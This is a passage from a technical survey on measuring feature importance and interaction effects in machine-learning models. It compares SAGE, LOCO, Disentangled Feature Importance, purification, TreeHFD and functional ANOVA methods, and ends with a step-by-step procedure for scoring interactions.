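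Marginal removal does not separate interaction from correlation either. In the example with the product term, if the correlation is 0.5 and $c$ is about 0.76 instead of $\sqrt6$, the two effects cancel again, and the normalised payoffs under marginal removal are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the same as for a plain sum of independent features.

### Shapley values as averages of LOCO scores

*Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026) summarises a related criticism that Verdinelli and Wasserman raised in 2024. Each gain that enters a Shapley value is a LOCO score calculated within a smaller set of features, so a SAGE value is a weighted average of LOCO scores from every submodel that contains the feature. Even for a linear model, this average depends on the data's distribution in a complicated way. Many of the submodels may also fit poorly, which makes the average hard to estimate.

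LOCO has its own weakness with correlated features. In a linear model, the LOCO score of $X_j$ is its squared coefficient times the variance of $X_j$ that the other features cannot predict. As the correlation grows, that variance shrinks and the score approaches zero, even if the coefficient is large. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion. One of their remedies is to divide the score by the unpredictable variance, which gives the squared coefficient.

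Averaging over submodels reduces the distortion, because some submodels lack the competing features, but does not remove it. If ten columns are identical copies of one informative measurement, each receives a tenth of the credit for its predictive power, and with a hundred copies each receives a hundredth. Verdinelli and Wasserman argue more generally that Shapley values can inherit the problem in high dimensions.

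*A Principled Approach* disputes that this is a distortion. For example, someone looking for features that carry unique information about house prices may want to discount the number of rooms because it overlaps with floor area. The disagreement is about what importance should mean, so calculation can't settle it.

### Making the features independent first

Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI), developed by Du and colleagues, replaces the correlated features with independent ones, scores those, and then transfers the scores back to the original features.

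The method first maps the features $X$ to latent features $Z$ that are independent of each other. The map comes from entropic optimal transport, a technique that matches one distribution to another while moving the data as little as possible, with a penalty that keeps the solution smooth. Each latent feature then receives its total index for the prediction $\eta(Z)$. Finally, each original feature $X_l$ receives credit according to how strongly it varies with each latent feature:

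$$\phi_{X_l} = \sum_j \mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{Var}(\eta(Z) \mid Z_{-j}) \left(\frac{\partial S_l}{\partial z_j}\right)^2\right], \qquad S_l(z) = \mathbb{E}[X_l \mid Z = z].$$

For normally distributed features, and without the smoothing penalty, the map is linear, $Z = \Sigma^{-1/2}X$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. If the outcome is also linear, the scores match Genizi's 1993 division of $R^2$ among correlated predictors, and for standardised features they add up to the model's predictive power.

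In the example where only the first of two features matters and their correlation is 0.6, DFI gives the first feature 0.82 and the second 0.18. These are the conditional SAGE values, and algebra shows that the two methods agree for any linear outcome of two standardised normal features. Like conditional SAGE, DFI therefore credits a feature that the model does not use. *A Principled Approach* criticises DFI for this and warns of false discoveries. Du and colleagues regard the behaviour as intended. They recommend LOCO for selecting features and present DFI as a way to describe which measurements carry a shared signal.

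That purpose makes sense in their application. They analyse 611 HIV-1 samples with 832 features in 14 groups, and the outcome is whether a virus resists the antibody VRC01. Several groups describe overlapping parts of the same binding region, so under a measure of added value, much of their information would count as redundant. DFI gives the highest scores to sites that vary together with the antibody's binding footprint, sites linked to the sugars that shield the virus, and the footprint itself.

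DFI and SAGE give different scores when features interact. The total index counts an interaction in full for every latent feature involved, so the scores add up to more than the predictive power, as LOCO scores do for independent features. In the example with $c = \sqrt6$ and a correlation of 0.5, each original feature receives 79 per cent of the variance, and the scores total 157 per cent. In the example where uncorrelated features are summed, each receives 50 per cent. DFI can thus distinguish these two cases, which no score based on $v$ alone can do.

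However, the excess measures interaction between the latent features rather than the original ones, and the map can create this interaction. Let $Y = X_1^2$, with the same correlation of 0.5 between $X_1$ and an unused $X_2$. Since $X_1$ is a weighted sum of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, squaring it produces a term in $Z_1 Z_2$. One eighth of the variance then counts as interaction, although $Y$ depends only on $X_1$. In the example with $c = \sqrt6$, the latent interaction accounts for 57 per cent of the variance, compared with DIP's 26 per cent.

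The scores also depend on the chosen map. As two normal features with variance 1 approach perfect correlation, the linear map gives each of them half of their joint predictive power. Du and colleagues also discuss a map that puts the whole shared signal into one latent feature, which gives each of the two features full credit for that signal. They describe DFI as a family of estimands and ask users to report the transport cost, the latent distribution and the strength of the penalty along with the scores.

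## Estimating interaction contributions on real models

The examples so far mostly took the model and its payoffs as known. In practice, an analyst has a trained model, a limited number of rows and a computing budget. A real interaction can disappear, or a spurious one can appear, at several steps between the data and the score.

### Interactions that the model never learned

Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, can miss interactions between features that have no main effects, despite the method's reputation for handling interactions well (Blum, Hiabu and colleagues, 2024, *Hidden Variables unseen by Random Forests*).

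This happens because the standard tree-growing algorithm makes one cut at a time and always picks the feature and threshold that reduce squared error most. Suppose the outcome contains the product $(X_1-0.5)(X_2-0.5)$, where both features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Wherever the algorithm cuts $X_1$, the average of $X_2$ is still 0.5 on both sides, so the product averages zero on both sides and the cut does not reduce the error. A further cut on $X_2$ would reduce it, but the algorithm does not consider later cuts when it chooses the current one. If other features have main effects, it cuts on those instead.

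Blum and colleagues simulated 500 rows from

$$Y = 10\,\big(X_1-\tfrac12\big)\big(X_2-\tfrac12\big) + \sum_{j=3}^{6} X_j + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance 1. They repeated this 100 times and tuned every method by cross-validation. The errors below are relative to the true function, so they exclude the noise.

| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant guess | 1.03 |
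| Random forest | 0.51 |
| Extremely randomized trees | 0.42 |
| Random split random forest | 0.19 |
| Interaction forest | 0.15 |

The last two methods change how trees grow. An interaction forest also tries splits that use two features at once. A random split random forest makes a random split, optimises the splits that follow it, and keeps the best of several such attempts.

The product accounts for 0.69 of the 1.03 units of explainable variance. The random forest has an error of 0.51, so its predictive power is only 0.52 units. Its SAGE values would therefore add up to about half of what the features could explain, and the chart would not show that the other half is missing. The interaction forest's SAGE values would add up to about 0.87.

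Collecting more data helps only slowly. A random forest trained on a million rows still had a larger error than either of the two modified forests trained on 5,000. Restricting each cut to a random subset of features, a standard setting that sometimes forces a cut on $X_1$, did not help in this simulation either. But the weakness is specific to interactions without main effects. In another simulation with 30 features, where the interacting features also had strong main effects, the random forest and the random split version both had an error of 0.68, close to the interaction forest's 0.62.

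In *Do little interactions get lost in dark random forests?*, Wright, Ziegler and König (2016) studied the same problem in genetics. They simulated 1,000 people, some with a disease and some without, each with 100 SNPs (positions in the genome where people differ by a single letter). Two SNPs interacted, five had only main effects and 93 were noise. They tested 800 combinations of simulation settings and importance measures, repeating each 100 times.

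Wright and colleagues distinguish between capturing an interaction, which means ranking the two SNPs highly as individual features, and detecting it, which means identifying them as an interacting pair. The forests often captured interactions. Gini importance adds up how much a feature's splits improve the trees. With moderate effects and equally common variants, it ranked both SNPs in the top seven in almost all repetitions. Permutation importance did so less often.

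All three pairwise measures detected interactions poorly. They usually ranked the pair of SNPs higher when the two had only main effects than when they had only an interaction. One of the measures shuffles both SNPs together, so its score includes their main effects as well as their interaction. The best of the three compares a pair's joint importance with the sum of the two individual importances, as iLOCO does. Even the modest detection rates overstate how well the methods work, because the rankings left out every pair with a noise SNP. Only 21 pairs remained, so a random ranking would place the right one in the top ten 48 per cent of the time.

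Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that the "interaction only" setting also had main effects. Wright and colleagues generated the log-odds of disease from the product of the two SNPs, each recorded as 0, 1 or 2 copies of the rarer variant. Like logical AND, this product is partly additive. If the rarer variant makes up a share $p$ of all copies and the SNPs are independent, the pure interaction accounts for $(1-p)/(1+3p)$ of the product's variance. This is 50 per cent at $p = 0.2$ and 27 per cent at $p = 0.4$, the two values in the study. The forests captured the SNPs more often at the higher value, where the main effects are stronger.

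Lengerich and colleagues conclude, optimistically, that forests find interactions more readily when the features have strong main effects. The correction also means that the study never tested an interaction without main effects, the case where Blum and colleagues found the largest errors. The problem gets worse with more features. Winham, Colby and colleagues (2012), in *SNP interaction detection with Random Forests in high-dimensional genetic data*, found that as the number of SNPs grew, the chance of detection fell faster for interacting SNPs than for others. In high-dimensional data, forests effectively identified only SNPs with some main effect.

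No importance method can recover an interaction from a model that did not learn it. Refitting methods such as LOCO do not help if every refit uses the same learning algorithm. The practical safeguard is to train a different kind of model on the same rows and compare the losses on new data. In the simulation by Blum and colleagues, these losses would be about 1.51 for the random forest and 1.15 for the interaction forest, including the 1 that noise adds to each.

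### How the SAGE estimator works

An exact SAGE calculation needs the payoff of every subset of features. Covert and colleagues' algorithm estimates the average from random samples instead:

1. Draw a labelled row from data that the model has not seen, and a random order of the features.
2. Start from the average prediction and record its loss on that row.
3. Reveal the row's features one at a time. After each one, fill in the features that are still missing with values from $K$ other rows, average the $K$ predictions, and compute the loss of that average.
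4. Credit each feature with the fall in loss when it was revealed.
5. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average the credits.

The algorithm needs no further training but makes many predictions. With 12 features and 512 fill-in rows, each pass takes about 6,000 predictions, and 20,000 passes take about 120 million.

Step 3 averages the predictions before it computes the loss. If $K$ is small, the average is noisy and the noise raises the loss. With independent features and squared error, and with the starting guess also an average of $K$ draws, the contribution of a term $g_T$ becomes

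$$2\operatorname{Cov}(Y, g_T) - \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\operatorname{Var}(g_T).$$

For an exact model, this multiplies every SAGE value by $1 + 1/K$. In the worked example with the spurious term $2X_1X_3$, the term's contribution should be $-4$. The estimate is $-3.6$ on average with ten draws and zero with one draw, so a single draw doesn't penalise the spurious interaction. A few hundred draws make the error negligible.

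SAGE's official Python package, sage, stops sampling when the largest standard error of any score falls below a set fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The default is 2.5 per cent. This works well for ranking the main contributors but can leave small ones unresolved. If the highest score is 100 and the lowest is zero, the program may stop with a standard error of nearly 2.5, which is too large to separate two features that score 1 and 3. Halving the standard error takes four times as many passes. The rule also accounts only for noise from sampling rows and feature orders, not for uncertainty about how the model would differ if it were trained on a new sample.

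### Interactions created by unrealistic inputs

When features are correlated, this marginal fill-in evaluates the model in regions with few or no real rows. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, warns that marginal removal relies heavily on such regions, where a model may be inaccurate even if it predicts very well on real data.

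A small example shows how this can create an interaction. Let $X_1$ be a fair bit, $X_2$ an exact copy of it, and the target equal to both. Suppose the model returns $X_1$ when the two features agree and $X_1 + \tfrac12$ when they differ. The features never differ in the data, so the model's predictions are perfect and its predictive power is 1/4.

Marginal removal pairs each value of one feature with both values of the other. The payoff is then $3/16$ for $X_1$ alone and $-1/16$ for $X_2$ alone, which makes the Möbius coefficient of the pair

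$$\tfrac14 - \tfrac{3}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac18.$$

Half of the model's predictive power appears as synergy, although the extra $\tfrac12$ never affects a real prediction. The SAGE values, 1/4 and 0, don't reveal this problem because the changes to the standalone payoffs cancel in the average. Conditional removal never creates the impossible rows, and its coefficient of $-1/4$ correctly indicates that the second column is redundant.

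Software for conditional removal has improved. The standard choices in the sage package are marginal fill-in and fixed default values, but the R package xplainfi, which Burk and colleagues released in 2026, computes both marginal and conditional SAGE. Its conditional samplers include a normal distribution, conditional inference trees and adversarial random forests, which learn to generate realistic synthetic rows. Each sampler is itself a model of the features, and a poor one produces the unrealistic inputs that conditional removal is meant to avoid. For example, a normal distribution can fill in a yes-or-no feature with 0.4.

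The xplainfi documentation also warns that confidence intervals are often too narrow because analysts repeat the calculation on several random splits of the data and treat the results as independent, although the splits share most of their training rows. The package offers a correction. Like sage, it scores features but not the interactions between them, which require a different calculation.

### Decomposing a model when features are correlated

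One option is to decompose the model into terms and then measure how much each term contributes to performance. The formula in the opening section gives the terms when features are independent. For correlated features, Giles Hooker proposed a general version in 2007, building on work by Charles Stone. Hooker's version requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of only some of its features, so no function of $X_1$ alone or $X_2$ alone can predict any part of the pairwise term for $X_1$ and $X_2$. Terms for different features, such as the two main effects, may still be correlated.

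Bénard gives the solution for a product of two normal features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5:

$$x_1x_2 = 0.5 + 0.4(x_1^2 - 1) + 0.4(x_2^2 - 1) + \big[x_1x_2 - 0.4(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + 0.3\big].$$

The term in square brackets is the pure interaction. Its variance is 0.45, compared with 1.25 for the product. For two features, the pure interaction equals the residual from the additive model that DIP fits.

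### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues compute these terms with a method they call purification, which moves effects out of the interactions. It takes a model whose predictions are constant within cells, such as a tree ensemble, and a weight for each cell that reflects how common the cell is. The algorithm calculates the weighted average of each row of a pair's table, subtracts it from the row and adds it to the corresponding main effect. It then does the same with the columns, and repeats both steps until every average is zero. The model's predictions don't change.

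Logical AND with fair bits takes one round. Its table has a 1 in one cell and zeros in the other three:

| | Start: $X_2=0$ | Start: $X_2=1$ | After rows: $X_2=0$ | After rows: $X_2=1$ | After columns: $X_2=0$ | After columns: $X_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1=0$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| $X_1=1$ | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The final table is the pure interaction $(X_1-\tfrac12)(X_2-\tfrac12)$. With unequal weights the algorithm takes more rounds, but Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount left to move shrinks exponentially. In their tests, the first round moved almost all of the total.

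Skipping purification can be badly misleading. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the raw interaction between latitude and longitude placed the most expensive homes in the Pacific Ocean, an error that disappeared after purification. The method's weakness is that the analyst has to estimate the cell weights. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, observed frequencies and a mixture of the two, and the choice sometimes changed the effects dramatically.

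### TreeHFD

Bénard's algorithm, TreeHFD, takes a tree ensemble and a sample of rows, and needs no separate estimate of the feature distribution. For each tree, it extends all the cuts on each feature into a complete grid. Every main effect and pairwise term then has one unknown number per grid cell. Least squares chooses these numbers so that the terms add up to the tree's predictions while their averages stay close to zero, as Hooker's condition requires. Each term for the ensemble is the sum of that term over its trees.

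The running time grows linearly with the number of rows but exponentially with tree depth, so the method suits boosted ensembles of shallow trees. One run with 5,000 rows and 100 trees took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The analyst has to prune the trees in deep random forests before using the method.

Bénard tested the method on six normal features that all have pairwise correlations of 0.5, with the outcome

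$$Y = \sin(2\pi X_1) + X_1X_2 + X_3X_4 + \varepsilon.$$

The pure interaction in each product has a variance of 0.45. TreeHFD estimated both interactions with a mean squared error of 0.04 for boosted trees. For a random forest, the error was 0.10 for $\{1,2\}$ and 0.29 for $\{3,4\}$, so the forest's decomposition loses nearly two thirds of the $\{3,4\}$ interaction in the data. Bénard attributes the larger errors to forests choosing cuts one feature at a time. That fits the findings of Blum and colleagues, because $X_1$ has a strong sine-shaped main effect that leads the forest to cut on it, whereas $X_3$ and $X_4$ have only weak main effects.

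On nine public data sets, main effects and pairwise terms reproduced the boosted trees' predictions with an error of 0.1 to 3 per cent of the predictions' variance. This error can be small even when the model predicts the outcome poorly. On a nutrition data set, the error was 3 per cent, but the model explained only 20 per cent of the outcome's variance.

TreeSHAP, the usual tool for splitting tree predictions among features, separated main effects from interactions less cleanly than TreeHFD. In the California data, TreeSHAP assigned 16 per cent of the output's variance to the interaction between latitude and longitude, while TreeHFD assigned 4 per cent.

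### An exact solution for categorical features

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give an exact solution to the problem when every feature is categorical. Their method needs only rows of data and the model's predictions for them, so it works for any model.

It builds the terms from simple functions that satisfy Hooker's condition automatically. For a single yes-or-no feature, the function is $1/p(0)$ when the feature is 0 and $-1/p(1)$ when it is 1, where $p$ is the probability of each value. Its average is zero because the probabilities cancel. For a pair, the function is the product of the two features' signs divided by the probability of that combination of values, so it averages to zero over either feature. A system of linear equations then determines how much of each function the model contains.

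If every combination of categories occurs, the solution is unique. Computing it took 0.5 seconds for a data set with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for one with 12,960. Real tables are usually far too sparse to contain every combination. Suppose that two binary features are never both 1. Only three combinations remain, and a constant plus two main effects can reproduce any function of them, so the data cannot show whether the features interact. When combinations are missing, Ferrere and colleagues add functions one at a time, simplest first, and skip any that the earlier ones already determine. This favours main effects by design. The search also slows down as the number of possible combinations grows.

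Main effects alone do not always approximate a model well. On a data set of 25,000 poker hands, they reproduced only 0.3 per cent of the variance in a neural network's predictions, because the value of a hand depends almost entirely on how its cards combine. On a data set of mushrooms with 22 features, they reproduced nearly all of the variance.

### The method for continuous features

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues extend the approach to continuous features. They use polynomials divided by an estimate of the features' density as the new building blocks, and fit the weights to the model's predictions by least squares. Like the categorical version, the method treats the model as a black box. The theory requires that no combination of feature values within the data's range be extremely rare, which rules out duplicate columns.

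Decomposing all the predictions for a data set took between 0.01 and 11 seconds on a laptop. The number of building blocks limits how many features and interactions the method can handle. With polynomials up to degree ten, main effects and pairwise interactions need 2,881 building blocks for eight features and would need 324,811 for 81. The published fits for the data set with 81 features use main effects only.

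The table shows the share of the variance in each model's predictions that the terms reproduced. An asterisk marks fits with main effects only.

| Data set | Boosted trees | Neural network | Explainable boosting machine | Neural additive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | |
| California housing | 0.86 | 0.88* | 0.89 | 0.94* |
| Census income | 0.91* | 0.94* | 0.90* | |
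| Electrical grid | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00* |
| Diabetes | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00* |
| Superconductors | 0.86* | 0.89* | 0.88* | |

Terms involving at most two features therefore reproduced more than 80 per cent of the variance for every model and data set. This does not show that interactions among three or more features provide less than 20 per cent of predictive performance.

Some of the shortfall is unrelated to larger interactions. The method missed 6 per cent of the variance of a neural additive model on the California data, although such a model is a sum of single-feature functions and so contains no interactions. It missed 11 per cent for an explainable boosting machine, which contains only main effects and pairwise interactions.

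More importantly, the table measures the variance of predictions, not the contribution to performance. Suppose that a model's output has a variance of 100 units, of which 85 come from accurate lower-order terms and 15 from a three-way interaction, with independent features and squared error. If the modelled interaction is half the size of the true one, it contributes 45 units of predictive power, or 35 per cent of the total of 130. If it is spurious, it contributes $-15$ units. The reconstruction score is 85 per cent in both cases. If the model missed a large interaction completely, as the random forests did, that interaction would add nothing to the output's variance.

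### Splitting the data into regions

Another way to handle interactions is to divide the data into regions where they are weak. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) attributes disagreement between importance measures to interactions and correlated features. If two measures remove features in the same way, their scores for a feature differ by a weighted sum of the interactions that involve it. GRANITE therefore searches for regions where the scores agree. It splits the data repeatedly, as a decision tree does, aiming for a small number of regions that a reader can understand.

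The table below shows the gap between each feature's full and pure effects, averaged over the regions, in the worked example with outcome $2X_1 + X_2 + 2X_2X_3 + 3X_1X_2X_3$.

| Split on | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 9 | 13 | 13 | 35 |
| $X_1$ | 0 | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| $X_2$ | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| $X_3$ | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| $X_2$ and $X_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Splitting on both $X_2$ and $X_3$ produces four regions. In each, the outcome is a constant plus a multiple of $X_1$, so every importance measure except PFI gives $X_1$ the same score within a region. That score is 25 units in the two regions where the multiple is 5 and 1 unit in the two where it is $-1$. PFI gives twice these scores.

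This is easy to read and shows that the effect of $X_1$ changes direction, which a global score cannot show. But the regional scores no longer add up to the model's performance. They average 13 of the 18 units, and the other 5 come from differences between the regions' average outcomes. $X_2$ and $X_3$ score zero everywhere because they are constant within each region, even though they define the regions and determine the effect of $X_1$. An analyst who wants to know what the features contribute overall also has to report the regions' average outcomes.

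Splitting can also reduce the disagreement between marginal and conditional removal that correlation causes. In an example by Herbinger and colleagues, $X_4$ tends to be higher when $X_3$ is $+1$ than when it is $-1$. Within a region where $X_3$ is fixed, $X_3$ provides no information about $X_4$, so the two removal methods agree. However, each region contains fewer rows, which makes loss estimates less precise, and a continuous feature may need many regions before its interactions become weak.

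### A practical procedure

An analyst can get a separate performance score for each interaction by combining a decomposition with the loss on new data. The steps below assume squared error.

1. **Divide the rows into three parts,** for training, decomposition and testing.
2. **Train three models on the first part:** an additive model, the usual flexible model, and one that can find interactions without main effects, such as an interaction forest. Compare their losses on the second part. If the additive model does as well as the others, none of them has learned a useful interaction. Otherwise, continue with the most accurate model.
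3. **Decompose that model with the second part of the data.** TreeHFD suits shallow tree ensembles, and the two methods by Ferrere and colleagues suit other models. Keep whatever the terms fail to reproduce as one additional term, the remainder.
4. **Score each term on the test rows** with Hentschel's rule, $2\operatorname{Cov}(y, g_T) - \operatorname{Cov}(f, g_T)$, where $f$ is the full prediction. The scores, including the remainder's, add up to the model's improvement over a constant guess, apart from any error in the average prediction.
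5. **Check the most important pairs by refitting.** For a pair $i$ and $j$, train a model that is the sum of two parts, one without access to $i$ and the other without access to $j$. The sum cannot contain any interaction between the two features, so the rise in test loss measures what their interactions contribute.
6. **Repeat the procedure on new random splits** to see how much the scores vary.

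Steps 3 and 4 require no training, so a run that checks five pairs takes eight model fits, and repeating it over ten splits takes 80. With ten features, computing every payoff by refitting would take 1,024 fits, and scoring all the pairs using iLOCO with data splitting would take 56.

When features are independent, the scores in step 4 are the Möbius coefficients. When features are correlated, the scores still add up to the total, but each includes half of any overlap with other terms, and splitting each score equally among its features no longer gives the SAGE values. Ko's component surgery, which deletes a term and measures the change in loss, is a useful check. If this change differs much from the term's score in step 4, the term overlaps with others, and its score depends on how the rule divides the overlap.

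The refit in step 5 does not depend on the decomposition, but it measures something slightly different because it removes every interaction that contains both features, including three-way and larger ones. In the worked example, the pair $\{1,2\}$ would score 9 units in step 5 and zero in step 4, and the difference would reveal the three-way interaction. Flexible models also vary from one training run to the next, so a small rise in loss may be noise.

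A large remainder in step 3 suggests that the pairwise terms leave out something important. Its score in step 4 shows how much the remainder contributes to performance, but not which features are responsible. For the poker hands, a decomposition into main effects would leave almost everything in the remainder.

For a boosted classifier, TreeHFD decomposes the log-odds, but the formula in step 4 applies to squared error on the scale of the predictions. An analyst can instead decompose the predicted probabilities with one of the black-box methods and score them by squared error, but converting log-odds to probabilities introduces additional interactions.
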